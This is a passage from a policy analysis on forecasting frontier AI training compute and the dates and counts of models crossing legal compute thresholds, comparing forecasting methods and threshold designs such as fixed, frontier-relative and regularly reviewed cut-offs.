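Division works well for the narrow interval. For the wide one, it puts the late limit ten months too early, because the lower edge of a widening band rises more slowly than the central line. Allowing for uncertain inputs therefore makes the early limit only four months earlier but the late limit 17 months later.

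### First crossings when compute can fall

Reading dates from the edges of an interval works if the series never falls back below the threshold after passing it. The largest run to date meets this condition because only a larger run can replace it. But one year's largest run can be smaller than the previous year's, and a developer's newest model can use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT had used more than the one before it.

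For a series like this, we need the distribution of the first-crossing time. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025), a study of general-purpose forecasting models, defines this time as the earliest step at which the series reaches the threshold, or "not yet" if the series has not reached it by the end of the forecast. The paper proves that separate distributions for each date cannot determine first-crossing probabilities, because they do not describe how the values on different dates depend on one another.

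Suppose that growth stalls with the trend 0.13 OOM below a threshold, and that each year's largest run scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM. Each year then has a 30% chance of a run above the threshold. The chance of at least one crossing in two years could be:

- 30%, if the same developer repeats a run of the same size, so that both years cross or neither does.
- 51%, if the years are independent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).
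- 60%, if a large run in one year always means a smaller one in the other.

All three cases have identical intervals for each year, so a forecaster has to simulate whole paths to choose between them. Each simulation draws a growth rate, keeps it for as long as such errors tend to last, adds each year's scatter and records the first year above the threshold. The share of paths that have crossed by each date is the first-crossing distribution. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that assuming independence underestimates how long high or low values persist.

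The shortcut introduces little error while growth is fast. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, a run one year before the central crossing date would have to land 2.8 standard deviations above the trend to cross the threshold, which has a chance of about 0.3%. A year after that date, the largest run is almost always above the threshold. Simulated paths matter most when growth pauses just short of a threshold.

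### Dates from a table of counts

A cumulative count of released models cannot fall, so a table of its percentiles directly shows when simulations reach a given count. Kumar and Manning's 95th percentile for models above 10^25 FLOP is 119 at the end of 2026, so at least 5% of their simulations have reached 100 models by then. The median is 117 at the end of 2027, so more than half have reached 100 by then. The 5th percentile is 103 at the end of 2028, so at least 95% have reached 100 by then.

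Interpolating within each year narrows these dates to a month. The next table gives the interpolated dates for the main forecast and three of the variants that Kumar and Manning published.

| Date of the 100th model above 10^25 FLOP | 5% of simulations | Half | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | August 2026 | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| Historical growth weighted 10% | October 2026 | October 2027 | after 2028 |
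| Historical growth weighted 50% | April 2026 | March 2027 | July 2028 |
| More compute for smaller models (k of 0.5 to 0.7) | May 2026 | November 2026 | August 2027 |

Raising the weight on historical growth from 10% to 50% brings the median date forward by seven months. Correcting for models missing from the database brings it forward by eight months relative to the main forecast, so incomplete data can matter as much as the choice of growth rate.

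These variants change the centre of the growth range but leave it narrow. As calculated earlier, the disagreement between the two growth estimates would justify a standard deviation of 1.26 instead of 0.5, which makes the 90% range for annual growth 2.0x to 6.2x. A rough recalculation can estimate the effect on the date. It assumes that

- each simulation keeps one growth rate from 2025 onwards,
- developers release about 15 new models a year for each OOM between the threshold and the largest run, as in the median forecast,
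- the share of compute used for training falls in 2027, as Kumar and Manning assume, and everything else stays at its median.

Once matched to the published median for 2025, this rule comes within three models of the published medians for 2026 to 2028. The hundredth model arrives between June and October 2027 with the original growth range, and between May 2027 and June 2028 with the wider range, so nearly all of the extra uncertainty is toward later dates.

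The full interval also includes uncertainty about the largest run's share and the spread of model sizes. If those errors are independent of the error in growth, the squared errors add, and the wider growth range moves the late limit from November 2028 to about February 2029 but hardly changes the early one. The true shift is probably larger, because growth matters more in simulations that produce few models. For example, reducing the weight on historical growth from 25% to 10% delays the median by three months, but it delays the late limit by at least one month and probably about seven.

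Some dates fall beyond the end of the table. For the fiftieth model above 10^26 FLOP, the early limit is April 2027 and the median is early 2028. The 5th percentile is still 45 models at the end of 2028, so the late limit can only be given as "after 2028".

### Distance from the frontier

Both legal thresholds already have models above them, so what remains uncertain is how many models will follow and who will train them.

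The number of models above a threshold that has already been passed depends less on compute growth than the date of a first crossing does. If frontier training compute had stopped growing after 2025, developers would still have kept releasing models above 10^25 FLOP, but none would ever reach 10^28 FLOP. At 22 models a year, the rate in Kumar and Manning's median for 2025, the total above 10^25 FLOP would rise from 45 to 100 by mid-2028. If compute grows 2.5x a year instead of 5x, the hundredth model above 10^25 FLOP comes about eight months later under the rule above, while a first crossing 1.3 orders of magnitude away comes 17 months later.

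In Epoch AI's scenarios, the first model crosses 10^28 FLOP in 2027, 2028 or 2029. Kumar and Manning's table is compatible with 2028 and 2029 but implies no more than a 5% chance of 2027. More than half of their simulations have crossed by the end of 2028, and at least 5% have not. If historical growth gets only 10% of the weight, at least half have still not crossed by then, and if it gets 50%, at least 5% cross during 2027. For a crossing in 2027, a developer would have to publish a model with 20 times Grok 4's compute within the next 13 months, which looks unlikely unless undisclosed runs have already used more compute than Grok 4.

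The American laws mainly place duties on developers, so the number of companies matters more there than the number of models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers, and 19 of them are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Doubling the number of models could therefore add many new companies or none. Firm evidence put only xAI above 10^26 FLOP at that time, and the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI were disputed.

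Developers also differ in how far they are below a threshold. A developer whose largest model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP is 0.7 OOM below the American one. It will cross in a year if its training runs grow as fast as the frontier has, and in about 21 months if they grow only as fast as chip sales. An industry-wide interval is little help in predicting which growth rate a particular developer will follow.

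### From crossing to binding

Some duties depend on further tests, such as revenue. For a developer or model within a law's scope,

binding date = the latest of the crossing date, the date the duty applies and the date on which any other test is met

Illinois's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. This rule removes some of the uncertainty about the start date, because every company that qualifies before about 3 October 2027 will start on 1 January 2028. If a developer with enough revenue has an even chance of crossing 10^26 FLOP before that October date, there is a 50% chance that its duty starts on 1 January 2028, and the remaining probability is spread over the months and years after it. A one-year error in the forecast doesn't change the start date if the crossing still comes before October 2027.

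The revenue test in California and New York works similarly, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP in spring 2028 and first earns more than $500 million that year becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. A sales forecast is therefore more useful than a compute forecast for a company like this.

Other rules make duties start before the forecast dates. Both model-count forecasts date a model by its publication, but a European provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers normally know this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, so the duty to notify can arise around the start of training. If a frontier run lasts seven or eight months, as the recent trend implies, that is at least seven months before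 the forecast date, a gap about as large as the narrow interval's margin on either side. The American definitions have a similar effect because they cover a developer that has begun a run it intends to take past 10^26.

Scope then determines which crossings count at all:

- Territory. Four of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from Chinese developers, and the laws would not reach any that are offered only in China.
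- Type of model. Kumar and Manning consider it unclear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose AI cover image and video generators. Three of the 33 models generate video.
- Transition. Nearly all 33 came out before the European duties began, so any that were on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply.
- Modification. Epoch AI notes that EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that adapts another developer's 10^25 model could then come under the act after using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, well before it trains a model that large from scratch.
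- Release. A model that stays inside a company is missing from the counts, although some duties may still apply to it.

Finally, the parties may disagree about whether a crossing has happened. An outsider cannot be confident whether 22 of Epoch AI's 55 candidates (40%) crossed 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring training compute across different designs. They recommend that developers report two estimates, one from the hardware used and one from the size of the model and its data, so that a regulator can look for discrepancies. Even with exact records, the parties could disagree about what belongs in the total. For example, Epoch AI notes that when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

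Some of these disputes have no legal effect. For example, Epoch AI has two conflicting estimates for GPT-4.5. If the higher one is right, OpenAI had crossed 10^26 FLOP by early 2025. If the lower one is right, GPT-5 was probably below the threshold too, and OpenAI may not have crossed it until after August of that year. California's duties began in January 2026, so the difference matters only if OpenAI had still not trained a larger model by then. A similar dispute about a model released next year could determine whether a developer has any duties.

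### The costs of early and late forecasts

A forecast that predicts a threshold crossing too late leaves a regulator short of staff when the reports arrive. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate how many models will exceed a threshold may lack the capacity to apply their rules, or may burden too many companies. Their 95th-percentile estimate of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2027 is 84 higher than their median. A developer that relies on too late a date may owe a notification or a published framework that it hasn't prepared, and can be fined for missing the deadline.

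A forecast that puts the crossing too early causes other problems. The regulator pays specialists who have little to review, or persuades lawmakers to raise the threshold, exempting models it could still have examined. A developer pays for compliance work before it needs to, or shrinks a training run to avoid duties that were further off than it thought.

The best date to be ready depends on the ratio of these costs. Let a be the cost of each month of being ready too soon and b the cost of each month of being unready after the crossing. Waiting one more month saves a if the crossing has not yet happened and costs b if it has. The two balance on the date when

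probability that the crossing has happened = a / (a + b)

If being unready is four times as bad, that probability is 20%. The three-year example reaches it after 2.7 years with fixed inputs and after 2.4 years with uncertain ones. An agency that mainly fears being unready should therefore start only about three months earlier if it accounts for uncertainty in the inputs.

For a decision where acting too soon is four times as bad as acting too late, such as raising a threshold, the probability is 80%. The best date then moves from 3.4 years to 3.8, about six months later. Two offices of the same government using the same forecast could reasonably plan for dates almost a year and a half apart.

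## Wider intervals and rules that depend less on forecasts

Forecasters can replace a fixed input with a range, and lawmakers can write rules whose coverage depends less on compute growth. But wider intervals require probabilities that nobody has measured, and changing thresholds make it harder for developers to predict their duties.

### Simulating all the inputs together

The most complete method is to give every input a probability distribution and simulate them all at once. Epoch AI's projection of model counts already does this for price-performance, duration and the spread of model sizes. A full version would add investment, the number of models and the number near the frontier:

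1. Choose a distribution for each input, and decide how long errors in it last.
2. Choose the correlations between inputs.
3. Draw a value for every input, then calculate the largest run and the number of models above the threshold in each year.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and read the percentiles from the results.

To give two inputs a correlation of ρ, the program draws two independent standard normal numbers, a and b. It uses a for the first input and ρa + √(1 − ρ²)b for the second, then converts each number to that input's distribution.

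The correlations matter most for extreme outcomes. Epoch AI's conservative scenario sets investment, the number of models and the number near the frontier all to low values. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being that low. The chance that all three are that low is 0.1% if they are independent, about 1.6% if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they always move together. The historical record is too short to distinguish these cases. With 16 yearly observations, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.8.

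Forecasters can avoid guessing a correlation by modelling its cause. *Authors’ Response to: “Health Opportunity Costs and Expert Elicitation”*, a reply to critics of a study of health spending, calls this approach well established, though it concedes that the assumption behind it may be hard to demonstrate. The assumption is conditional independence, meaning that inputs are unrelated once the common cause is known. For compute, the common cause might be AI revenue. Suppose there is a 20% chance that revenue disappoints, in which case investment and chip supply each have an even chance of falling far below trend. Otherwise, each has a 5% chance. The probability that both fall far below trend is then

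0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 5.2%

Each input alone has a 14% chance of falling that far, so a simulation that treated them as unrelated would give only 2%.

The output of a joint simulation looks equally precise whether the input distributions came from data or from guesses, so a forecaster who publishes one should say which inputs are guesses and show how the result changes with other reasonable choices.

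### Putting probabilities on scenarios

A simpler method keeps the existing scenarios and gives each one a probability. The law of total variance then combines the uncertainty within scenarios with the differences between them:

total variance = Σ p s² + Σ p (m − M)²

Here p is a scenario's probability, m its average outcome, s the standard deviation within it, and M the overall average, Σ p m. Draper split the variance in much the same way when recalculating the 1980 oil forecasts.

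Epoch AI's three scenarios have 61, 235 and 528 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, without probabilities. In the example below, both the probabilities and the spread within scenarios are illustrative. Each scenario has a normal distribution centred on the published count, with a standard deviation of 25% of that count (15, 59 and 132 models). With probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the results are:

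- overall average: 0.25 × 61 + 0.5 × 235 + 0.25 × 528 = 265
- variance within scenarios: about 6,100
- variance between scenarios: about 28,100
- total: about 34,300, a standard deviation of 185

The standard deviation is three times that of the median scenario, and 82% of the variance comes from differences between scenarios. Doubling the assumed spread within scenarios would raise the total standard deviation only to 230.

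A bell curve with this average and spread would have a 90% interval from −40 to 570 models. A negative count is impossible, so the next table takes its ranges directly from the combined distribution.

| Probability of conservative, median, aggressive | Average | Standard deviation | 90% range | Chance of more than 300 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 247 | 126 | 61 to 528 | 20% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 265 | 185 | 48 to 639 | 31% |
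| 40%, 50%, 10% | 195 | 150 | 43 to 528 | 16% |
| 10%, 50%, 40% | 335 | 190 | 61 to 680 | 45% |

The ends of the range depend only moderately on the probabilities, but the chance of more than 300 models nearly triples from the lowest row to the highest. An agency deciding whether to prepare for 300 models would in effect be relying on whoever chose the probabilities. Recent evidence doesn't settle which probabilities are right. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP started well below Epoch AI's median forecast in 2025, which favours the conservative scenario, but the large cloud companies have spent more than they planned, which favours the aggressive one.

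Combining only three scenarios also leaves artificial gaps in the distribution. With the 25%, 50% and 25% weights, it gives a 17% chance of 50 to 80 models but only a 1.5% chance of 100 to 130. Nothing about the industry makes the second range so much less likely; the gap exists because Epoch AI happened to choose scenario values of 61 and 235. Joint simulation avoids this by letting each input take any value between the extremes.

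### Asking experts

Some inputs have too little history to fit a distribution, so forecasters ask experts for one. For its scenarios, Epoch AI used forecasts from 13 staff members, who each gave a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Because they work with the same data, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so their average is less reliable than that of 13 independent forecasters.

Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* asked for intervals with a 75% chance of containing each of four outcomes. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' intervals, and laypeople did even worse. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the experts' intervals would have had to be at least 1.7 times as wide to reach 75%. All four outcomes concerned the same pandemic, so the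 misses are closer to one failure than to four independent ones.

Two methods can reduce this overconfidence. One is to have experts give estimates before and after a group workshop. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* did this for risks to New Zealand bays, and the experts' intervals were wider afterwards. Another is to test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* used this method in three African countries. The individual experts were overconfident despite training, but their weighted combination was statistically accurate in all three countries. That accuracy is partly built in, because the researchers measured it on the same questions they used to set the weights.

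For compute, the test questions could cover the cloud companies' capital expenditure or memory prices in the next quarter. The answers would be known within months, but skill at forecasting one quarter ahead may not carry over to forecasts for 2030.

### Using past forecast errors

Forecasters can also build intervals from past forecast errors instead of from the inputs, as Lee and Scholtes did. They calculate the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon and put a range of that width around the new forecast.

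The closest precedent is in energy, where the US Energy Information Administration publishes a reference projection each year with several scenarios around it. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) compared these projections with actual outcomes for 18 quantities, including oil prices and electricity sales. In projections published from 2003 to 2014, the range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values. For every quantity, the best interval based on past data described the uncertainty significantly better than the scenarios did. A normal distribution with the standard deviation of past errors was the best method for nine of the 18.

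Epoch AI's range of 61 to 528 should do better than 14%, because it runs between plausible extremes, whereas the energy scenarios were small variations on a reference case.

Even in energy, Kaack and colleagues had only about 30 yearly projections, and they warn that the errors may change as models, technology and regulation change. They also found that correcting for the average past error usually made the projections worse. A forecaster who finds that the model counts projected for 2025 were too high should therefore be cautious about lowering all the later projections.

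Error-based intervals can still be too narrow. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* tested them on deaths in 23 countries. Two versions with a stated probability of 95% contained 91% and 86% of outcomes, while a standard statistical interval contained 93%. The standard interval did worst in winter, when flu epidemics make deaths hardest to predict, containing only 85% of outcomes compared with 89% for the better of the two error-based versions.

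There is almost no record of how far compute forecasts have missed. In Epoch AI's backtest, projections made two years ahead missed the number of new models in 2024 by 5 on average. If errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 1.25 times the average miss, so a 90% interval would extend about 10 models on each side. Applied to Epoch AI's median projection of about 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, this gives a range of 10 to 30. That range is likely to be too narrow, because the backtest covers only one target year and errors probably grow with the number of models.

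For short records, Kaack and colleagues suggest using the past variability of the quantity itself instead. With compute, this would mean comparing growth in one three-year period with growth in others, but the data since 2010 contain only five such periods that don't overlap.

### When a wider interval stops helping

An interval can reflect the uncertainty accurately and still be too wide to plan with. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates and two extrapolation methods, their confidence limits ran from 25 to 2,007 models. An agency cannot base its hiring on a range that wide. It can use the probability that the count will exceed what its present staff can handle, but only if the forecaster publishes that probability or a full distribution as well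 as the limits.

Some forecasters have concluded that scenarios are more useful than probability ranges. The Bank of England used to publish fan charts, which show a forecast as shaded bands of probability. In a 2024 review, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank eliminate them and use scenarios more, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform after Bernanke review*. He argued that scenarios would show the reasons for policy choices and test how robust those choices were. He also wanted the Bank's staff to learn from past forecast errors and quantify risks, according to the Bank's summary.

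Bernanke's argument fits an institution that sets policy and has to explain it, but a state agency planning its staffing still needs probabilities. Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing both scenarios and a probability distribution, since scenarios show how a forecast works and what it assumes.

For the earlier three-year example, a forecaster could publish two lines:

- If investment, prices and run length grow as assumed, the largest run will be between a third of the central figure and three times it (90% interval).
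- Allowing for errors in those assumptions, it will be between a ninth and nine times the central figure.

The gap between the lines shows how much the forecast depends on the assumptions. Publishing the conditional forecast also lets readers check later whether the model or its inputs were wrong.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Lawmakers can reduce the need for forecasts by changing the quantity that triggers a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, used a training cost of $100 million. Forecasters can work out which training runs a dollar threshold covers without predicting hardware prices. They still need to predict spending, which is the larger source of error, and lawmakers would have to specify whose prices count.

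A threshold can also be set relative to the largest existing model. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies that model every three months, and for the next three months the rule covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's training compute. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover 17 new models in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028.

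The median stays level because the cut-off rises as models grow. If chips become cheaper and every developer trains a model twice as large, the cut-off doubles too and the rule covers the same models. Errors in forecasts of investment, prices and supply therefore have little effect on the count, as long as they affect all developers equally.

The count is still uncertain, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35 models a year, mainly because the largest run's share of training compute is hard to predict. The actual counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. An agency with a frontier-relative rule would no longer need to forecast growth, but it would need to plan for some years having two or three times as many models as others.

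The regulator must also know how much compute the largest model used. If Grok 4 is the largest known run, the cut-off would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But if another developer has an undisclosed model of 10^27 FLOP, the cut-off should be 10^26 FLOP. With about 15 models per OOM, using the lower cut-off would add four or five models a year to the count. An error of a factor of five, which is possible when Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, would change the count by about ten. Mandatory reports would give a regulator better figures than outsiders have, at least for models in its market.

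Erben and colleagues warn that developers might disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. For example, a company that announced a very large run early could raise the threshold above its other models. They suggest using the trend across frontier models instead of a single run, because the trend would be harder to manipulate. But a threshold that rises along a projected trend again depends on a forecast. For example, a threshold that starts one OOM below the largest run and rises 5x a year would pass the largest model after 17 months if frontier growth stopped, and would then cover no new models. If growth slowed to 2.5x a year, this would take a little over three years.

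### Regular review and early notification

Another option is to set the threshold as a fixed number but update it often. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let the 10^26 threshold rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP now, and later adjusting it to keep roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models in scope.

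That target of 10 to 20 models suits the staff available. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which would leave about two to four people for each model. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, however, the number of new models above 10^26 FLOP exceeds 20 as early as 2027, so a single increase in the threshold would keep the number within the target for about a year.

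Their summary suggests reviews twice a year, covering the number of models in scope, recent gains in capability and evidence of more efficient algorithms. In the detailed chapter, they compare three approaches and lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body:

- Automatic thresholds need no decision, but they create planning uncertainty and may miss gains from better algorithms.
- Fixed review dates are predictable, but developers can time their releases around them, and a review may come too late after a sudden advance.
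- Continuous assessment can respond fastest, but it needs more staff, and developers may face unexpected duties when the threshold changes.

Frequent review largely removes the problem of uncertain inputs, because the inputs have little time to drift. Erben and colleagues calculate that a six-month review must allow for a twofold increase in training compute. With the errors from the three-year example, the 90% interval six months ahead has a half-width of 0.41 OOM with fixed inputs and 0.43 with uncertain ones. Three years ahead, the half-widths are 0.49 and 0.94.

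Legal procedure reduces this advantage. Because the EU's objection period lasts three to six months, a twice-yearly review would have to look 9 to 12 months ahead. A six-month cycle is unrealistic in California, where the Legislature has to make any change. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding projections of future thresholds to soften the effect on developers. They also mention minimum periods between changes and an emergency procedure.

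Notification replaces the forecast of a threshold crossing with the developer's own plan. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer learns more about a model's compute. The first is infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, which gives regulators the most time but leaves total compute very uncertain. Architectural design follows at 1 to 3 months, and scaling experiments at 2 to 6 weeks. Erben and colleagues prefer the fourth point, when the developer commits chips and a final configuration to the run. The last two, the start and end of training, come too late for preventive oversight.

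By the time a developer commits chips to a training run, it has already bought or leased them, so prices, supply and investment are no longer unknown for that run. The developer can report the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest planned duration. A regulator can multiply these to check the total compute. Erben and colleagues would require a fuller report after training and another when the model is final.

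The study's summary puts the commitment typically three to four weeks before training, but its detailed chapter says days to two weeks. This inconsistency matters little for staffing, because training usually takes another two to six months. That is enough time to reassign evaluators but probably not to recruit them, so agencies still need a forecast for their longer-term budgets. The method also assumes that training has a clear start. For models that developers update continuously, Erben and colleagues suggest notification when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

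None of these designs helps if capability stops depending on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime uses training compute and none attaches duties to inference, the computation a model does while answering. It says developers could reach frontier capability below a threshold by, among other ways, reusing parts of existing models or using more computation for inference. Even a regulator that knew exactly how many models exceed a threshold could then miss some of the riskiest models.

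### How the designs respond to shocks

The next table compares four ways of setting a threshold under three shocks. It assumes, as a rule of thumb, about 15 new models a year for each OOM below the largest run. The first shock is a lasting 25% rise in hardware prices with budgets unchanged, which makes every run 0.10 OOM smaller. In the second, a chip shortage slows growth from 5x to 2.5x a year for two years, leaving the frontier 0.6 OOM lower. In the third, a government blocks the release of a new model three times as large as any other.

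| Threshold | Prices rise 25% | Two years of slower growth | Largest model blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 1 or 2 fewer models a year | 9 fewer | 1 fewer |
| One OOM below the largest released model | No change in count; cut-off 0.10 OOM lower | No change in count; cut-off 0.6 OOM lower | About 6 more |
| Starts one OOM below the frontier, then rises 5x a year | 1 or 2 fewer | 9 fewer | 1 fewer |
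| The 15 largest new models each year | No change | No change | A smaller model takes its place |

Losing nine models would matter much more under the rising schedule than under the fixed threshold. The schedule would normally cover about 15 new models a year, so only about six would remain. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would still cover about 25 new models in 2028 instead of 34.

The frontier-relative rule works well under price and supply shocks but poorly under the blocked release. Removing the largest model lowers the cut-off by 0.48 OOM, which brings seven smaller models into scope, while one large model drops out. A regulator could avoid this by including unreleased models when it measures the frontier, if developers have to report them.

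Regular review limits how long an error can last. If growth slows unexpectedly from 5x to 2.5x a year, a threshold set for the faster rate is 0.15 OOM too high after six months. Adding three to six months for the legal procedure raises the error to between 0.23 and 0.30 OOM, or three to five models a year. A further review can then correct it.

The choice of design also affects when individual developers come under the rule. A slowdown delays this under a fixed threshold, but under a frontier-relative rule it can bring smaller developers in earlier if it slows the frontier more than it slows them. For a developer 0.7 OOM below a fixed threshold, the price rise delays the crossing by about two months and slower growth delays it by nine months. Under a frontier-relative rule, a developer below the cut-off crosses only by growing faster than the frontier. One that starts 0.3 OOM below and grows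 6x a year, while the frontier grows 5x, needs nearly four years. If a shortage holds the frontier to 2.5x but this developer still grows 5x, it crosses in one year.

If developers must notify the regulator early, a shock that comes before a developer commits its chips delays both the notice and the crossing of the threshold. A late delivery after that point delays only the crossing, because the regulator has already received the notice. No design protects a forecast against repeal, or against a federal law that overrides the state laws.

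### Legal certainty and models that drop out

Moving thresholds make it harder for developers to plan. The problem is worst for a rule covering the 15 largest new models each year, because a developer cannot know whether its model qualifies until its competitors have released theirs. The problem is milder for a cut-off tied to the largest model to date. That cut-off normally only rises, so a developer planning a run below it knows the run will stay outside the rule unless the regulator later finds that it overestimated the largest model's compute. Announcing each quarter's threshold in advance would help, although training runs often last longer than a quarter.

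The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models. Heim and Koessler argue that this means the most advanced models at any given time, because lawmakers who meant the models of a particular date would have named that date for legal certainty. On their reading, the Commission has to update the 10^25 FLOP threshold as the frontier advances, so a developer that relies on it staying fixed may be mistaken.

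The more serious objection is that a model doesn't become safer because someone else trains a larger one. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware leaves the risk from each model unchanged, so a regulator that raises the threshold because hardware has become cheaper accepts more risk. Evidence that models of a given size are harmless, or that society has adapted to them, would better justify raising it. Kumar and Manning likewise say the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier.

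Better algorithms make this objection stronger. A cut-off of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would exempt a new model trained with slightly less compute than Gemini Ultra, which was at the frontier when EU lawmakers agreed on the act in December 2023. Epoch AI reports estimates of algorithmic progress between 1.8x and 5.3x a year. At those rates, an exempt model trained three years later could perform as well as one trained with 6 to 150 times as much compute using 2023 methods.

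A law could use two thresholds to limit this risk. Developers would notify the regulator of every model above a fixed level, such as 10^25 FLOP, while full evaluations would apply only to models within one order of magnitude of the largest. On Kumar and Manning's medians for 2028, this would mean notices for 48 new models and evaluations for 15 of them. If the forecast were too low by 20 models, most of the extra work would be reading notices, which takes far less effort than evaluating models. The regulator would still need a way to examine dangerous models trained with less compute. Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold.
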